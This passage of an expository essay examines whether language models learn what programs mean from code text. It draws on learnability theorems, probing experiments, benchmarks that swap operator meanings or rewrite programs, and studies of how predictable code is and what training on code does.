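Other programs have a different number in place of 5. For every such number, the learner must be able to tell whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`. If M is 100, they are equal in the program with 5 but not in the program with 200.

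Suppose M is infinity, so that the oracle always answers yes. The learner can ask only finitely many questions. Say it asks about 5, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and then stops. It would have received the same three answers if M were 1,000,001, so it writes down the same representation in both cases. But the two languages disagree about larger numbers:

| Number in the program | `leq()` if M is infinity | `leq()` if M is 1,000,001 |
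|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,000,000 | True | True |
| 2,000,000 | True | False |

The learner must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because M could always be one more than the largest number it asked about.

The proof depends on M possibly being infinite and on the numbers in the programs having no limit. If M had to be finite, the learner could count upwards until it got a no. Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote that if the numbers had a limit, the learner could find M by binary search, halving the range each time. With numbers up to a million, that takes 20 questions. Another footnote gives a harder variant, in which M is a secret list and the program checks whether a number is on it. Halving doesn't work there because the learner has to ask about each number separately, so with the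 same limit it could need a million questions.

The two theorems don't support the idea that code is easy to learn from text. The languages that the learner can't master, in the second theorem, are made from Python, and the cause is a feature that nearly all code has. A name such as `leq` can stand for something different in every program, so there are infinitely many facts to learn about it. If `leq()` had one value everywhere, the learner could find it with a single question.

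They also don't show that Python can't be learned from text. Under Merrill and colleagues' definition, a learner can emulate any single language whose rules a computer can carry out, because those rules could be built in. Failure arises when the learner has to work out which of infinitely many languages it is dealing with. A real model is in a somewhat similar position, since it has to learn Python's rules from examples. But the programs it encounters are limited in size, and people find it useful despite its mistakes. Merrill and colleagues suggest a version of their question that would tolerate errors, but leave it unanswered.

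An undocumented limit is a closer everyday parallel to M. Suppose a program sends files to an online service, and every upload so far has worked. However many uploads succeed, they won't show whether the service has a maximum file size, but a sentence in its documentation would.

This differs from the limit in Cheng and Cotterell's theorem. Their listener knows every rule but not the situation, so overhearing "yes" a thousand more times wouldn't reveal what the woman was asked. Merrill and colleagues' learner lacks one fact about the language, which a line of text could supply. Cheng and Cotterell think both results point to the same lack of a link to something outside language. That describes their own result well but fits the Python languages less well, because a learner that knew M could work out everything else from the text.

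### Training networks on equations

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested what actual networks learn from assertions. They invented a small logic language whose expressions combine T (true) and F (false) with "and", "or" and "not". For example, "(not T) or T" is true. They trained a network the size of a small GPT-2 on hundreds of millions of lines, each stating that one expression equals another. Neither side of an equation was ever just T or F, so no line directly gave an expression's value.

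To find out what the network had learned, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the network's internal states for two unfamiliar expressions whether the expressions were equal. The probe was right 98.8% of the time. On an untrained network it was right half the time, which is chance, so the probe wasn't computing the logic by itself. The researchers also tested the trained network without a probe, by leaving a blank in an equation and comparing the probabilities the network gave to T and F there. The correct one had the higher probability 97% of the time.

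A second version of the language kept the grammar but changed the rules. In it, "not T" also reverses the value of every T in the neighbouring part of the expression, so the value of T depends on its surroundings. Probe accuracy fell to 79.9%. Losing strong transparency made the language harder to learn, though the network still did much better than chance. A second type of network, which learns by filling in blanks using the text on both sides, had a larger drop, from 95.4% to 50.4% on the test without a probe. The difficulty therefore depends on the type of network as well as on the language.

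The result that bears most directly on Bender and Koller's reply concerns which equations the network saw:

| Training lines for each pair | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| a=b, b=a, a=a, b=b | 98.8% |
| a=b, a=a, b=b | 92.7% |
| a=b, b=a | 50.3% |
| a=b only | 50.5% |

Leaving out the reversed equation lowered the probe's score by 6 points. Leaving out "a=a" and "b=b" lowered it to chance, even though every equation in the data was still true. Merrill and colleagues' theorems assume a learner that can interpret the oracle's answers from the start. A network trained on text has to learn what the equals sign does, and this one did so only when its data included lines like "a=a", which a programmer would have little reason to write.

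Bender and Koller were therefore right that assertions don't come with their own interpretation, but wrong that a developer has to build one into the learner, because the right mix of text was enough here. It isn't clear how much this matters for real code. Wu, Merrill and colleagues didn't check whether a small share of "a=a" lines would be enough, and GitHub also has other explanations of the equals sign, for instance in comments and tutorials.

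Wu, Merrill and colleagues also tried an English case. "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" pick out the same man, so swapping one for the other usually doesn't change whether a sentence is true. But "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true while "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, if she is his neighbour and doesn't know he went to space. Philosophers call this referential opacity. The researchers proved that a language with such contexts can't be strongly transparent if a sentence's meaning is built from the meanings of its parts.

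They then tested the largest GPT-2 and BERT, an earlier Google model, using a probe to predict whether swapping the name for the description could change a sentence's truth. The probe scored 100% on simple sentences, but it could have done that by detecting verbs such as "wants". So the researchers joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and made the swap in one of them. Accuracy fell to about 50% for both models. After further training on 10,000 labelled examples, the models still did no better than chance, but with more examples they eventually came close to 100%. Both models date from 2019 or earlier, so the failure doesn't show what current models can do. The later success is also hard to interpret, because the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had found a subtler shortcut.

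### Learning to follow variables

Learners have since done better in experiments on small programming languages. Jin and Rinard trained a network on 500,000 programs that steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. In the training text, each program followed five pairs of grids, which showed the grid before and after the program ran but not the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

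Jin and Rinard then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the network's internal states after each instruction. The best probe reached 82%. A probe might learn the rules of the robot language by itself, so they also trained probes to read the steps under altered rules. Those probes did worse, which suggests that the network had encoded the real rules. This is good evidence that a network can learn how a language works from next-token prediction. However, the training text paired inputs with outputs, which Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment leaves out, so the result isn't a counterexample to it. The programs also had no loops or branches.

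Variables break strong transparency. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network on 17-line programs made of assignments such as `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, ending in a query for the value of one variable. To find the value of `w`, the network has to trace it back through `j` and `k` to 2, ignoring irrelevant chains of assignments. After training, it was right on more than 99.9% of new programs.

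At first the network only guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began favouring whatever number stood on the first or second line, which was often the answer. It learned to follow the chains of variables only later. If the experiment had stopped halfway, a researcher would have concluded that networks can't handle variables or, if every test program had its answer near the top, that this one already could.

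Other networks can fail to learn how a program changes its variables. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, used transcripts of Python sessions that shuffle the values of five variables and occasionally print one. A small model from the Qwen3 family learned to predict the printed values when prints were frequent, but it rapidly lost this ability as they became rarer. It never learned a harder version in which each command shuffled all the variables at once. Qwen3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current chatbots. A transformer trained from scratch on the harder version also failed. Another type of network, which updates a running summary as it processes each token, learned the harder version and kept working on sequences longer than any it had trained on.

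Those transcripts showed every shuffle, so the text determined the answer. The transformers still didn't learn to compute it when they had to produce the printed value directly. The unstated premise of step 4 was therefore false for these networks.

Developers of code models now act as if ordinary code is poor at teaching models what programs do. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes next-token prediction as giving only a "sparse signal" about this, and adds 1.3 million examples that pair a program with a trace of its execution. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), Code World Model, from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, was trained on traces from more than 120 million Python functions and reliably predicts, line by line, how programs run. *Debugging code world models* (2026) explains that such traces pair each statement with a snapshot of the variables after it has run.

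Training on traces can greatly improve how well a model predicts a program's execution. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), a general-purpose Llama model, prompted to predict a program's complete state line by line, was right 10.6% of the time. Models trained on traces did far better, and predicted the order in which lines run with at least 95% accuracy. A trace is text, but a computer had to run the program to produce it, so models trained on traces get large amounts of the grounding that Bender and Koller withheld. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) tests whether models apply a language's rules or lean on familiar patterns by giving them the formal rules explicitly.

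### Where the context is

Around 1970, the logician Richard Montague rejected the idea that English lacks a formal semantics, which might otherwise explain how it differs from code. He saw no important theoretical difference between English and the artificial languages of logic, and wrote rules that assign precise truth conditions to a fragment of English, much as the five rules above assign results to Python.

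His method deals with ambiguity by giving a sentence more than one derivation. "John believes that a fish walks" can mean that John has a particular fish in mind, or only that he thinks some fish walks. *Logical Computational Linguistics* (2026) derives each reading of such sentences from explicit rules. "Every man believes that a fish walks" has three readings, since the men may all have the same fish in mind, each may have his own, or none may have a particular fish in mind.

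Linguists have extended this approach to much of natural language, so a lack of rules can't be the whole difference between prose and code. But Montague's rules list the possible readings of a sentence without choosing between them. And a rule for "that" or "I" has to refer to something outside the sentence, such as what the speaker is pointing at or who is speaking. Merrill and colleagues make the same distinction. In a closed program, one with no user input or outside settings, the text and the programming language's rules completely specify the program's state, whereas the meaning of "that" can change with the state of the world.

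The value of `x + 2` depends on context, just as the meaning of "with the briefcase" does. But the context for `x + 2` is in the earlier lines of the same program, while the context for a sentence is partly in the surrounding text and partly in the situation where it is used.

Plenty of programs aren't closed, and then their text leaves something open too:

| Program | What the text leaves open |
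|---|---|
| `print(int(input()) + 2)` | the number the user types |
| `print(3 / 2)` | the version: Python 2 prints 1, Python 3 prints 1.5 |
| a list [a, b], swapped if a random number is below 0.5 | the order of the list |
| in C, `x + 1 > x` when x is the largest whole number its type can hold | the result, because the rules of C don't define one |

A program that takes input still has a kind of fixed meaning, because its text determines what it will do for anything the user might type. Bender and Koller therefore define the meaning of a Java program as a function from inputs to outputs. What the user will type is a fact about the world, like the location of the briefcase.

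Randomness produces the same sort of gap. Siems and colleagues give the example of the swapped list and group it with hidden machine settings and calls to outside services. After the possible swap, a reader lacks 1 bit of information about the order. If the program then prints the first item and it is `a`, the reader gets that bit back. In real code, print statements and assertions reveal part of the program's state in the same way, and between them a reader can only track the probabilities.

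Versions cause a subtler problem for a learner, because GitHub contains code written for both Python 2 and Python 3. Some old tests assert that `3 / 2` equals 1, and newer ones that it equals 1.5. Merrill and colleagues considered a corpus whose authors hold different beliefs, and an oracle that counts two expressions as equal if any author would. They proved that a learner then cannot determine what the expressions mean, even by asking the oracle unlimited questions. Real files are more informative than that oracle because they usually contain other signs of their version. For example, `print "hello"`, without brackets, runs only in Python 2.

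The C example is the one case in the table where knowing more about the world doesn't help, because the text and the rules are both complete and still don't fix what the program does. The C standard calls signed integer overflow undefined behaviour, so a compiler may do anything with it. One compiler may treat `x + 1 > x` as always true, while another may produce code in which the sum wraps around to a large negative number and the comparison is false.

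*CodeAlchemy* gives a rough idea of how much published code depends on something outside itself. It had a model rewrite 4 million files as self-contained, predictable programs, ran each one three times, and discarded about three-quarters because the traces were empty or didn't match. That figure doesn't separate programs that varied from programs that failed to run, and some of the faults may have come from the rewriting. Even so, a file from GitHub is often less self-contained than the four-line example suggests.

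Programmers can usually fill these gaps by writing down the missing fact. They list the exact version of each library, fix the starting number of the random generator, or save a service's reply and test against the copy. A speaker can add a few missing facts, such as who had the briefcase, but no one has a list of everything a stranger would need to be told.

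## Whether models follow the rules of code or its usual patterns

The rules of a programming language can explain why models do better on code only if the models use those rules. Models might instead do well because programs are repetitive. Thousands of published loops add up a list with nearly the same code, so a model could often guess what a loop does without working through it.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing the rules but keeping the syntax, for instance by declaring that `+` now means subtraction. A model that applies the rules should change its answer, while one that relies on familiar patterns will answer as before. Researchers can also rewrite a program so that it looks different but does the same thing. A model that applies the rules should then keep its answer, while one that relies on patterns may not.

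### Swapping plus and minus

*PLSemanticsBench* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could replace an interpreter if it had the rules of the language in writing. The language was a small subset of C with integers, `if` and `while`, but no functions. Each prompt contained the grammar, a formal semantics and a program, and the model had to give the final value of every variable. Random strings replaced descriptive variable names such as `maxIter`, so the names gave no hints.

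They then altered the rules in two ways. One version swaps the meanings of familiar symbols: `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or". The other replaces operators and keywords with letters from an ancient script that rarely appears in training data, and the supplied rules define what each letter does.

Here is a program under the swapped meanings:

```
int n;
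n = 1;
while (n > 5) {
    n = (n - 1);
};
```

Under the usual rules of C, 1 is not greater than 5, so the loop never runs and n stays at 1. Under the swapped rules, `>` means "less than" and `-` means addition:

| n | Is `n > 5` true? | New value from `n - 1` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 |
| 2 | yes | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 4 |
| 4 | yes | 5 |
| 5 | no | the loop ends |

The answer is 5. A model that gives `>` its usual meaning will answer 1. A model that uses the new meaning of `>` but the usual meaning of `-` will count down from 1 forever, since every number it reaches is less than 5. Running the program correctly takes five comparisons and four additions, so the model must apply an altered rule nine times. If it makes a mistake one time in twenty, it gets all nine right only 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

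Altered rules also occur in ordinary programming. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, the 2026 revision of the same study, includes a few lines of valid Python that redefine `+` for a new kind of number, so that adding 3 to 10 prints 7.

### How far accuracy falls

The revised study covers eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier. They are Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini, o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The table gives the accuracy of six of them on 162 short programs that the researchers adapted from code people had written:

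| Model | No rules given | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 80% | 89% | 2% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to reason in steps | 68% | 65% | 3% | 27% |

In the first column, most of these models scored nearly as well without the usual rules in their prompts as with them, because they had already learned how C behaves. A high score in that column is therefore no evidence that a model used the rules in its prompt.

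Most of the models could follow unfamiliar rules to some extent when the symbols were new, but not when the symbols already had a meaning. QwQ got 86% of the programs right with letters it had rarely processed and 7% with `+` and `-` swapped, although both versions required the same kind of calculation. Reasoning step by step didn't help with the swapped meanings. It raised Llama 3.3's score from 25% to 77% under the usual rules, but with the meanings swapped, the score fell from 5% to 2%.

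The researchers had checked that the models could read the notation by asking them to match rules with English descriptions, and most models scored nearly perfectly. But when the researchers wrote the swapped rules in a second, coarser style of notation, QwQ's score rose from 7% to 71%, and o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how well a model follows altered rules.

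Longer programs were harder even for the best models. A program generator produced 165 programs with a median length of 794 lines and loops nested six deep. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% under the usual rules, 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with new symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 55%, 17% and 23%. Part of the drop with new symbols may be due to longer inputs, because the rare letters doubled the number of tokens in a typical program.

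The number of steps a program takes to run doesn't explain the fall. In a third set, which a language model had translated from contest solutions, the median program takes 180 steps, against 190 for the generated ones. With swapped meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% on the translated programs and 39% on the generated ones. The generated programs have much longer code, and they combine loops and variables in ways that people rarely would. The test can't separate the effects of these two differences.

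Step 4 of the argument, that learning from text should go further for code than for prose, only requires models to learn a language's ordinary rules and apply them to new programs. The swapped meanings also test whether models can discard those rules on request, which is stricter than necessary. With no rules in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 73% of the generated programs, GPT-5-mini solved 57% and QwQ solved 16%. A model can hardly have memorised the results of randomly generated 800-line programs, so the best models of 2025 did apply the usual rules to unfamiliar code, though far from reliably.

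In another task, models had to give the complete execution trace, with the rule used at each step. Only four of the eleven models got any traces right, even on the short programs, and the best score was 35%. One misnumbered rule makes the whole trace wrong, so the score doesn't show how many steps a model got right.

### Judging whether a program is valid

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether the models had failed because the tasks needed so many steps. They asked for a much shorter answer: given the rules and a program, the model had to state whether the program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. They took 491 valid programs from the earlier study and made five faulty copies of each, for a total of 2,946 programs. One copy divides by zero, one computes a remainder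 with a divisor of zero, one uses a variable it never declared, and the other two have `break` or `continue` outside a loop.

They tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Qwen and Ministral 3 families. The strongest, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, scored 98% on the short programs under the usual rules, 71% with swapped meanings and 88% with new symbols. Random guessing scored about 18%. On the generated programs it scored 90%, 57% and 57%, so the shorter answer didn't remove the difficulty.

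Across all the models, though, new symbols hurt performance more than swapped meanings on the short programs, with median drops of 32 and 19 percentage points. This reverses the earlier result, probably because of the particular errors the researchers chose. Swapping operators doesn't change `break` and `continue`, and it disguises only one of the five errors. When `*` stands for division, division by zero is written as `3045 * 0`, which looks legal if read as multiplication. A model that missed every such line would get a sixth of the programs wrong and lose about 17 points, while the three best models lost 18 to 27. The new symbols also replaced `break` and `continue`, and the models became much worse at detecting the two errors that involve them.

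Some wrong answers were nearly right. One five-line program sets a variable to 0 and then takes the remainder of 156 divided by it. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly identified a remainder by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23, so Marinov and colleagues counted the answer as wrong. A similar error would also make a complete trace wrong.

### The same behaviour in different words

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, changed the programs but not the rules of Python. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and seven open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model a function and an input and asked for the output with an explanation. Most of the models could try up to five times and were told after each wrong answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out in late 2025, and none of the studies in this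 section tested a model released in 2026.

Experts then read the explanation behind each correct answer on 479 programs from programming contests, without knowing which model had written it:

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 38.6% | 55.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6% | 10.3% |
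| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 0.2% |

The true share of lucky answers may be higher for the small models, because the experts seem to have been lenient. One function checks whether "a" is the acronym of "an" and "apple". The small model GraniteCode answered "True". When told this was wrong, it switched to "False", the only other option. Its explanation gives the words' first letters as "an", but they are "aa". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska still present this as an example of sound reasoning.

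Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also rewrote the programs in five ways that leave the behaviour unchanged. They renamed variables, swapped the sides of comparisons (`n % 2 == 0` became `0 == n % 2`), exchanged the two branches of an `if`, converted `for` loops to `while` loops, and unrolled loops by moving the last pass or two outside the loop. After unrolling, GPT-5.2's score fell from 97.1% to 29.0%, and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%. They conclude that the models lack a stable understanding of what programs mean, and that more scale or more training on code won't fix this.

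These drops may largely reflect how the researchers counted. Their tables give the share of the benchmark's programs that a model got right in rewritten form, but a program without a suitable loop can't be unrolled. If such programs count as misses, a perfect model would also score badly. The scores fit this explanation, because each of the nine models kept between 24% and 33% of its original score after unrolling, whether it had started at 33% or at 100%. If the models had failed to understand unrolled loops, the stronger ones should have kept a larger share.

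Counting can't explain every drop. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% after variables were renamed, so nearly all the programs must have had renamed versions, yet Gemini 3 fell to 68.1%. Renaming also lowered Gemini 3's score on a second set of 800 short functions, from 76.8% to 66.2%, while GPT-5.2 gained a point. Gemini 3 may have been trained on the contest programs, since they were published in 2024, and renaming could easily disrupt its recall of the answers. So Gemini 3's answers probably depended on variable names, which don't affect a program's result. The evidence that GPT-5.2 depended on surface form is much weaker.

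### Describing every run at once

Predicting one output requires a model to follow one run of a program. A formal specification covers every run and is written in a language that a computer can check. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced FormalBench, a benchmark in which models write such specifications for 700 Java programs. A verification tool then tries to prove that each program meets its specification.

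In one example, a method starts with a number `num` and adds 2 to it `t` times. The specification has to state that the result is `num + 2*t`, as long as `t` isn't negative and the numbers stay within Java's limits. The tool also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. Here, the invariant is that the running total equals `num + 2*(i − 1)` after i − 1 passes. A model can't find this by recalling one typical output, because the invariant has to hold for all values of `t`.

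Given a plain request, the best models wrote a provable specification for about 10% of the programs. The highest score, 16.6%, came from DeepSeek-V3 with worked examples and instructions for breaking the task down. The study also covered GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and open models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't reflect current models.

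They also mix two abilities, understanding a program and writing a rare notation. With plain requests, about a quarter of the replies were invalid, often because the model wrote ordinary comments instead of specifications. Other replies used a summation sign that the verification tool can't reason about, even though a sum might describe the program correctly. When Le-Cong and colleagues gave the three best models descriptions of their errors, with guidance and examples, the success rate rose from 16% to 20%.

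They also rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour. Between 27% and 39% of the specifications that had passed on the original program failed on a rewritten one, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the worst affected. But overall success rates fell by less than 2 percentage points, so some programs must have succeeded only after rewriting. Because the researchers sampled the models' replies with some randomness, some of these reversals might have occurred even if a model had received the same program twice.

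### Program state inside a network

These tests all evaluate a model by its answers. Jin and Rinard instead looked inside the network that writes programs for a robot on a grid. Their control tested whether the probes read the robot's state from the network or computed it from the instructions so far.

They kept the programs and the internal states the same, changed what the instructions mean, and trained new probes to find the robot's new positions. In a mild version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In a drastic one, "turn right" meant "move forward", "move" meant "turn left", and the other three instructions changed too. If the internal states held only a list of instructions, a new probe should learn the altered meanings as easily as the original ones.

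| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right traded | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear, the simplest | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| one-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe scored highest with the real meanings of the instructions. The strongest scored 82.3%, but it also reached 76.1% with meanings the network had never learned, so much of its score could come from the probe itself. The simplest probe can compute very little on its own, so its 10-point gap is better evidence that the network had learned some of what its instructions do. Swapping left and right made less difference, probably because the robot's new path is mostly a mirror image of the old one.

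The timing also suggests that the network learned the meanings. Through the first half of training, its programs were often repetitive and only about 10% were correct. It then learned to write varied programs, and in the last quarter the share of correct ones rose from 25% to over 90%, along with the probes' accuracy. Jin and Rinard also suggest that the network represents what it is about to write, because a probe could predict the robot's state two instructions ahead. The evidence for this is weaker, because the strongest probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the state wouldn't change, and the simpler probes did worse than that assumption.

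The control also suggests another explanation for the `+` and `-` results. The robot's real position was easier to read from the network's internal states than the position it would have had under altered rules, because the network had built the real meanings of the instructions into those states. If larger models do the same with `+`, they would tend to add even when a prompt defines the symbol as subtraction. A low score when the meanings are swapped could then come from a model that had learned the ordinary rules of C thoroughly, or from one that had learned only the usual patterns of C code.

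## In what senses models do better on code

Step 5 of the argument, that models do in fact do better on code, covers four different claims:

- Code is easier to predict than prose, token by token.
- Code in a model's training text improves its reasoning about other things.
- A model solves more problems when it reasons in code than when it reasons in prose.
- Models can finish more of a programmer's work than of a lawyer's or an editor's.

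Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a server log that repeats one line thousands of times with a new timestamp is easier to predict than a program, but nobody would expect a model to learn reasoning from it. The quality of the evidence also varies a lot between claims.

### Predicting the next token

In *On the Naturalness of Software* (2012), Hindle, Barr and colleagues showed that code is predictable. They used n-gram models, which count how often short sequences of tokens occur and predict the next token from the last few. They scored the predictions in bits per token, as developers do in pretraining. In a later magazine version of the paper, the best score for English was just under 8 bits per token, while some Java code scored below 2. These scores correspond to probabilities of roughly 1 in 256 and 1 in 4 for the correct next token.

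Java's strict grammar explains some of this. But when Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one Java project, it did worse on other projects than on unseen lines from the same project. All the projects follow the same grammar, so the model must also have learned that project's own names and coding patterns.

Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, found a similar gap between five programming languages and three natural ones. For a small neural network, a typical Java token was about 4.3 bits easier than a token of general English. The researchers then compared Java with particular kinds of English:

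| Kind of English | Extra bits per token, compared with Java |
|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 4.2 |
| Science fiction novels | 4.1 |
| Essays by learners of English, mostly Korean | 2.4 |
| NASA directives | 2.4 |
| US federal law | 1.1 |
| Recipes | 1.1 |

Recipes and laws are much closer to Java than to Shakespeare in predictability. Casalnuovo and colleagues suggest that people rely on familiar phrases when writing is hard or when a misreading would do harm, and that programmers do this more than anyone. They included Shakespeare and science fiction to check whether limiting English to one author or one genre makes it as predictable as code, and found that it doesn't. The table fits their suggestion but doesn't test it, since recipes also cover a narrow range of subjects, which could explain their predictability.

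To remove the effect of grammar, they also gave a larger network the grammatical structure of each sentence or program, so that it only had to fill in the words. The gap between English and Java fell from 3.4 bits to 0.9. They stress that some of the gap remained, but the drop of about three-quarters seems at least as important.

In another test, they deleted keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and punctuation and words like "the" and "and" from the English, and the gap between Java and English instead grew to 6.6 bits. Rahman, Palani and Rigby (2019), in *Natural Software Revisited*, also removed syntax tokens but found code only slightly more predictable than English. They found technical discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about as repetitive as code. The disagreement may come from how the studies treated English, since deleting its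 most predictable words makes the rest harder to guess.

All of these models were tiny by today's standards, and the gap in bits has almost certainly shrunk. Scheibner and colleagues estimate that recent models need less than half a bit per character, or less than 3 bits per English word, so Java can no longer be 4 bits easier to predict.

Predictability is also a weak guide to what a model can do. After `for (i = 0; i < 10;` a programmer nearly always writes `i++)`, and a model can learn this by counting. The number of bits per token depends on how much of a program each token expresses. Haskell is a compact language that needs only two lines for a well-known sorting method, and it was about one bit per token less predictable than Java. Because a Haskell program may use fewer tokens, it could still contain fewer bits in total than a Java program that does the same thing.

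### Code in the training data

Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical...*, trained small networks from scratch, each on about 200 million tokens from one of ten programming languages or three collections of prose. They then tested each network on logic puzzles, with three solved examples in the prompt. In the main test, the network is given some facts and a hypothesis and must answer PROVED, DISPROVED or UNKNOWN.

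| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Haskell | 35% |
| Python | 34% |
| HTML | 33% |
| Java | 5% |
| Wikipedia | 14% |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0% |
| C4 (web pages) | 0% |

Uchiyama and colleagues conclude that programming languages contain something that brings out logical ability, but they acknowledge that even their best networks scored close to chance, which is about 33% with three possible answers. The networks trained on code had mostly learned to reply with one of the three labels. The network trained on FineWeb answered one puzzle with "CONTAIN", which wasn't an option, and then repeatedly copied a phrase from the prompt. So the test mainly measured whether a network could copy the format of the examples.

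HTML describes the layout of web pages and doesn't calculate anything, yet it did as well as Python. This counts against the idea that code helps because a program's text determines its result.

The researchers also altered the Python training text. Removing the comments lowered accuracy from 34% to 23%. Accuracy fell to zero if they then shuffled the names of variables and functions, which broke the links between different uses of a name. It also fell to zero if they kept the links but replaced every name with random characters. The networks therefore seem to have needed both the structure of the program and the ordinary words in its names. After further training on 10,000 solved puzzles, the prose network scored 50% and the Python network 34%.

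In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained networks of 374 million parameters on mixtures of web text and code, with five networks for each mixture. In one series, the total was always 132 billion tokens, so more code meant less prose. In the other, they kept all the prose and added code.

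More code in the training data helped in two areas, translating sentences into logical formulas and arithmetic. In translating new sentence structures with a simplified notation, the trend line rose by about 15 percentage points as the share of code went from zero to 100%. The researchers found that this gain didn't come merely from the networks getting better at balancing brackets. On arithmetic questions such as "What is 68824 times 42716?", when code replaced prose, performance was best with 40% to 50% code and then tended to decline.

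Training on more code made the networks worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at general knowledge ("How many legs do horses have?") and at working out what a speaker implies. In one example, the network has to decide whether "Ma'am, sharks never attack anybody" means yes or no as a reply to "But aren't you afraid?" These scores fell even when the researchers kept all the prose, so a shortage of prose can't be the whole explanation.

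Across the general test suite, code made results more varied and raised the upper quartile of the effects, but the average didn't change significantly in the comparison that Petty and colleagues report in most detail. The pattern fits the distinction between standing and intended meaning well, because code helped when the answer followed from the question by fixed rules and hurt when the answer depended on what a speaker meant.

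The reason code helped is less clear. Petty and colleagues list several features that might matter: code has a strict structure, programmers run tools that catch mistakes in it, its meaning is tied to what it does, and it combines the same names and functions in many ways. Step 3 relies on only one of these features, and the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the others.

Their networks were small, but they cite Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues, who found much the same with models of about 2.8 billion parameters. Those models got worse at natural-language tasks when more than 25% of the training text was code. Other studies they cite disagree with each other. One found that training on code makes models better at tracking objects as a text describes changes to them, which resembles following variables in a program. Another found no benefit on a set of tests from cognitive psychology.

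### The same problem in prose and in code

A model can reason in prose or write a program and run it. Running a program usually works much better on problems with exact answers, but the two methods differ in both the notation and what does the calculating. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a third method, in which the model writes a program and then works through it in text without running it.

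The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, finding routes through networks and solving problems with tables of partial results. They gave 1,113 separate problems, and six models tried each problem three times with each method. The models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral (which is built for programming), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Who does the calculating | Correct answers |
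|---|---|---|
| Reason in prose, with no code allowed | the model | 17.21% |
| Write a Python program and work through it in text | the model | 17.37% |
| Write a Python program and run it | the computer | 48.84% |

Changing the notation from prose to code made no measurable difference (0.15 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). Running the program added 31.47 points. The programs in the last two rows are identical, so that gain came entirely from execution.

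The multiplication question shows why. A model can easily write `print(68824 * 42716)`, and that line determines the answer, 2,939,885,984. But to work out the answer in text, the model has to multiply 25 pairs of digits and add the results with the right carries. If it got each product right 98% of the time, it would get all 25 right only 60% of the time, and it could still make mistakes in the addition. Code has no advantage over prose here, because the model has to do the same arithmetic either way.

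Tong and colleagues also compared running each program in Python with having the model work through it. In 33.08% of attempts, only Python got the right answer, and in 1.61% only the model did, usually because the program was wrong or crashed. When running the code failed, it gave a wrong answer in 70% of cases and hit a syntax error, a crash or a time limit in the rest. So the models had trouble writing correct programs as well as following them.

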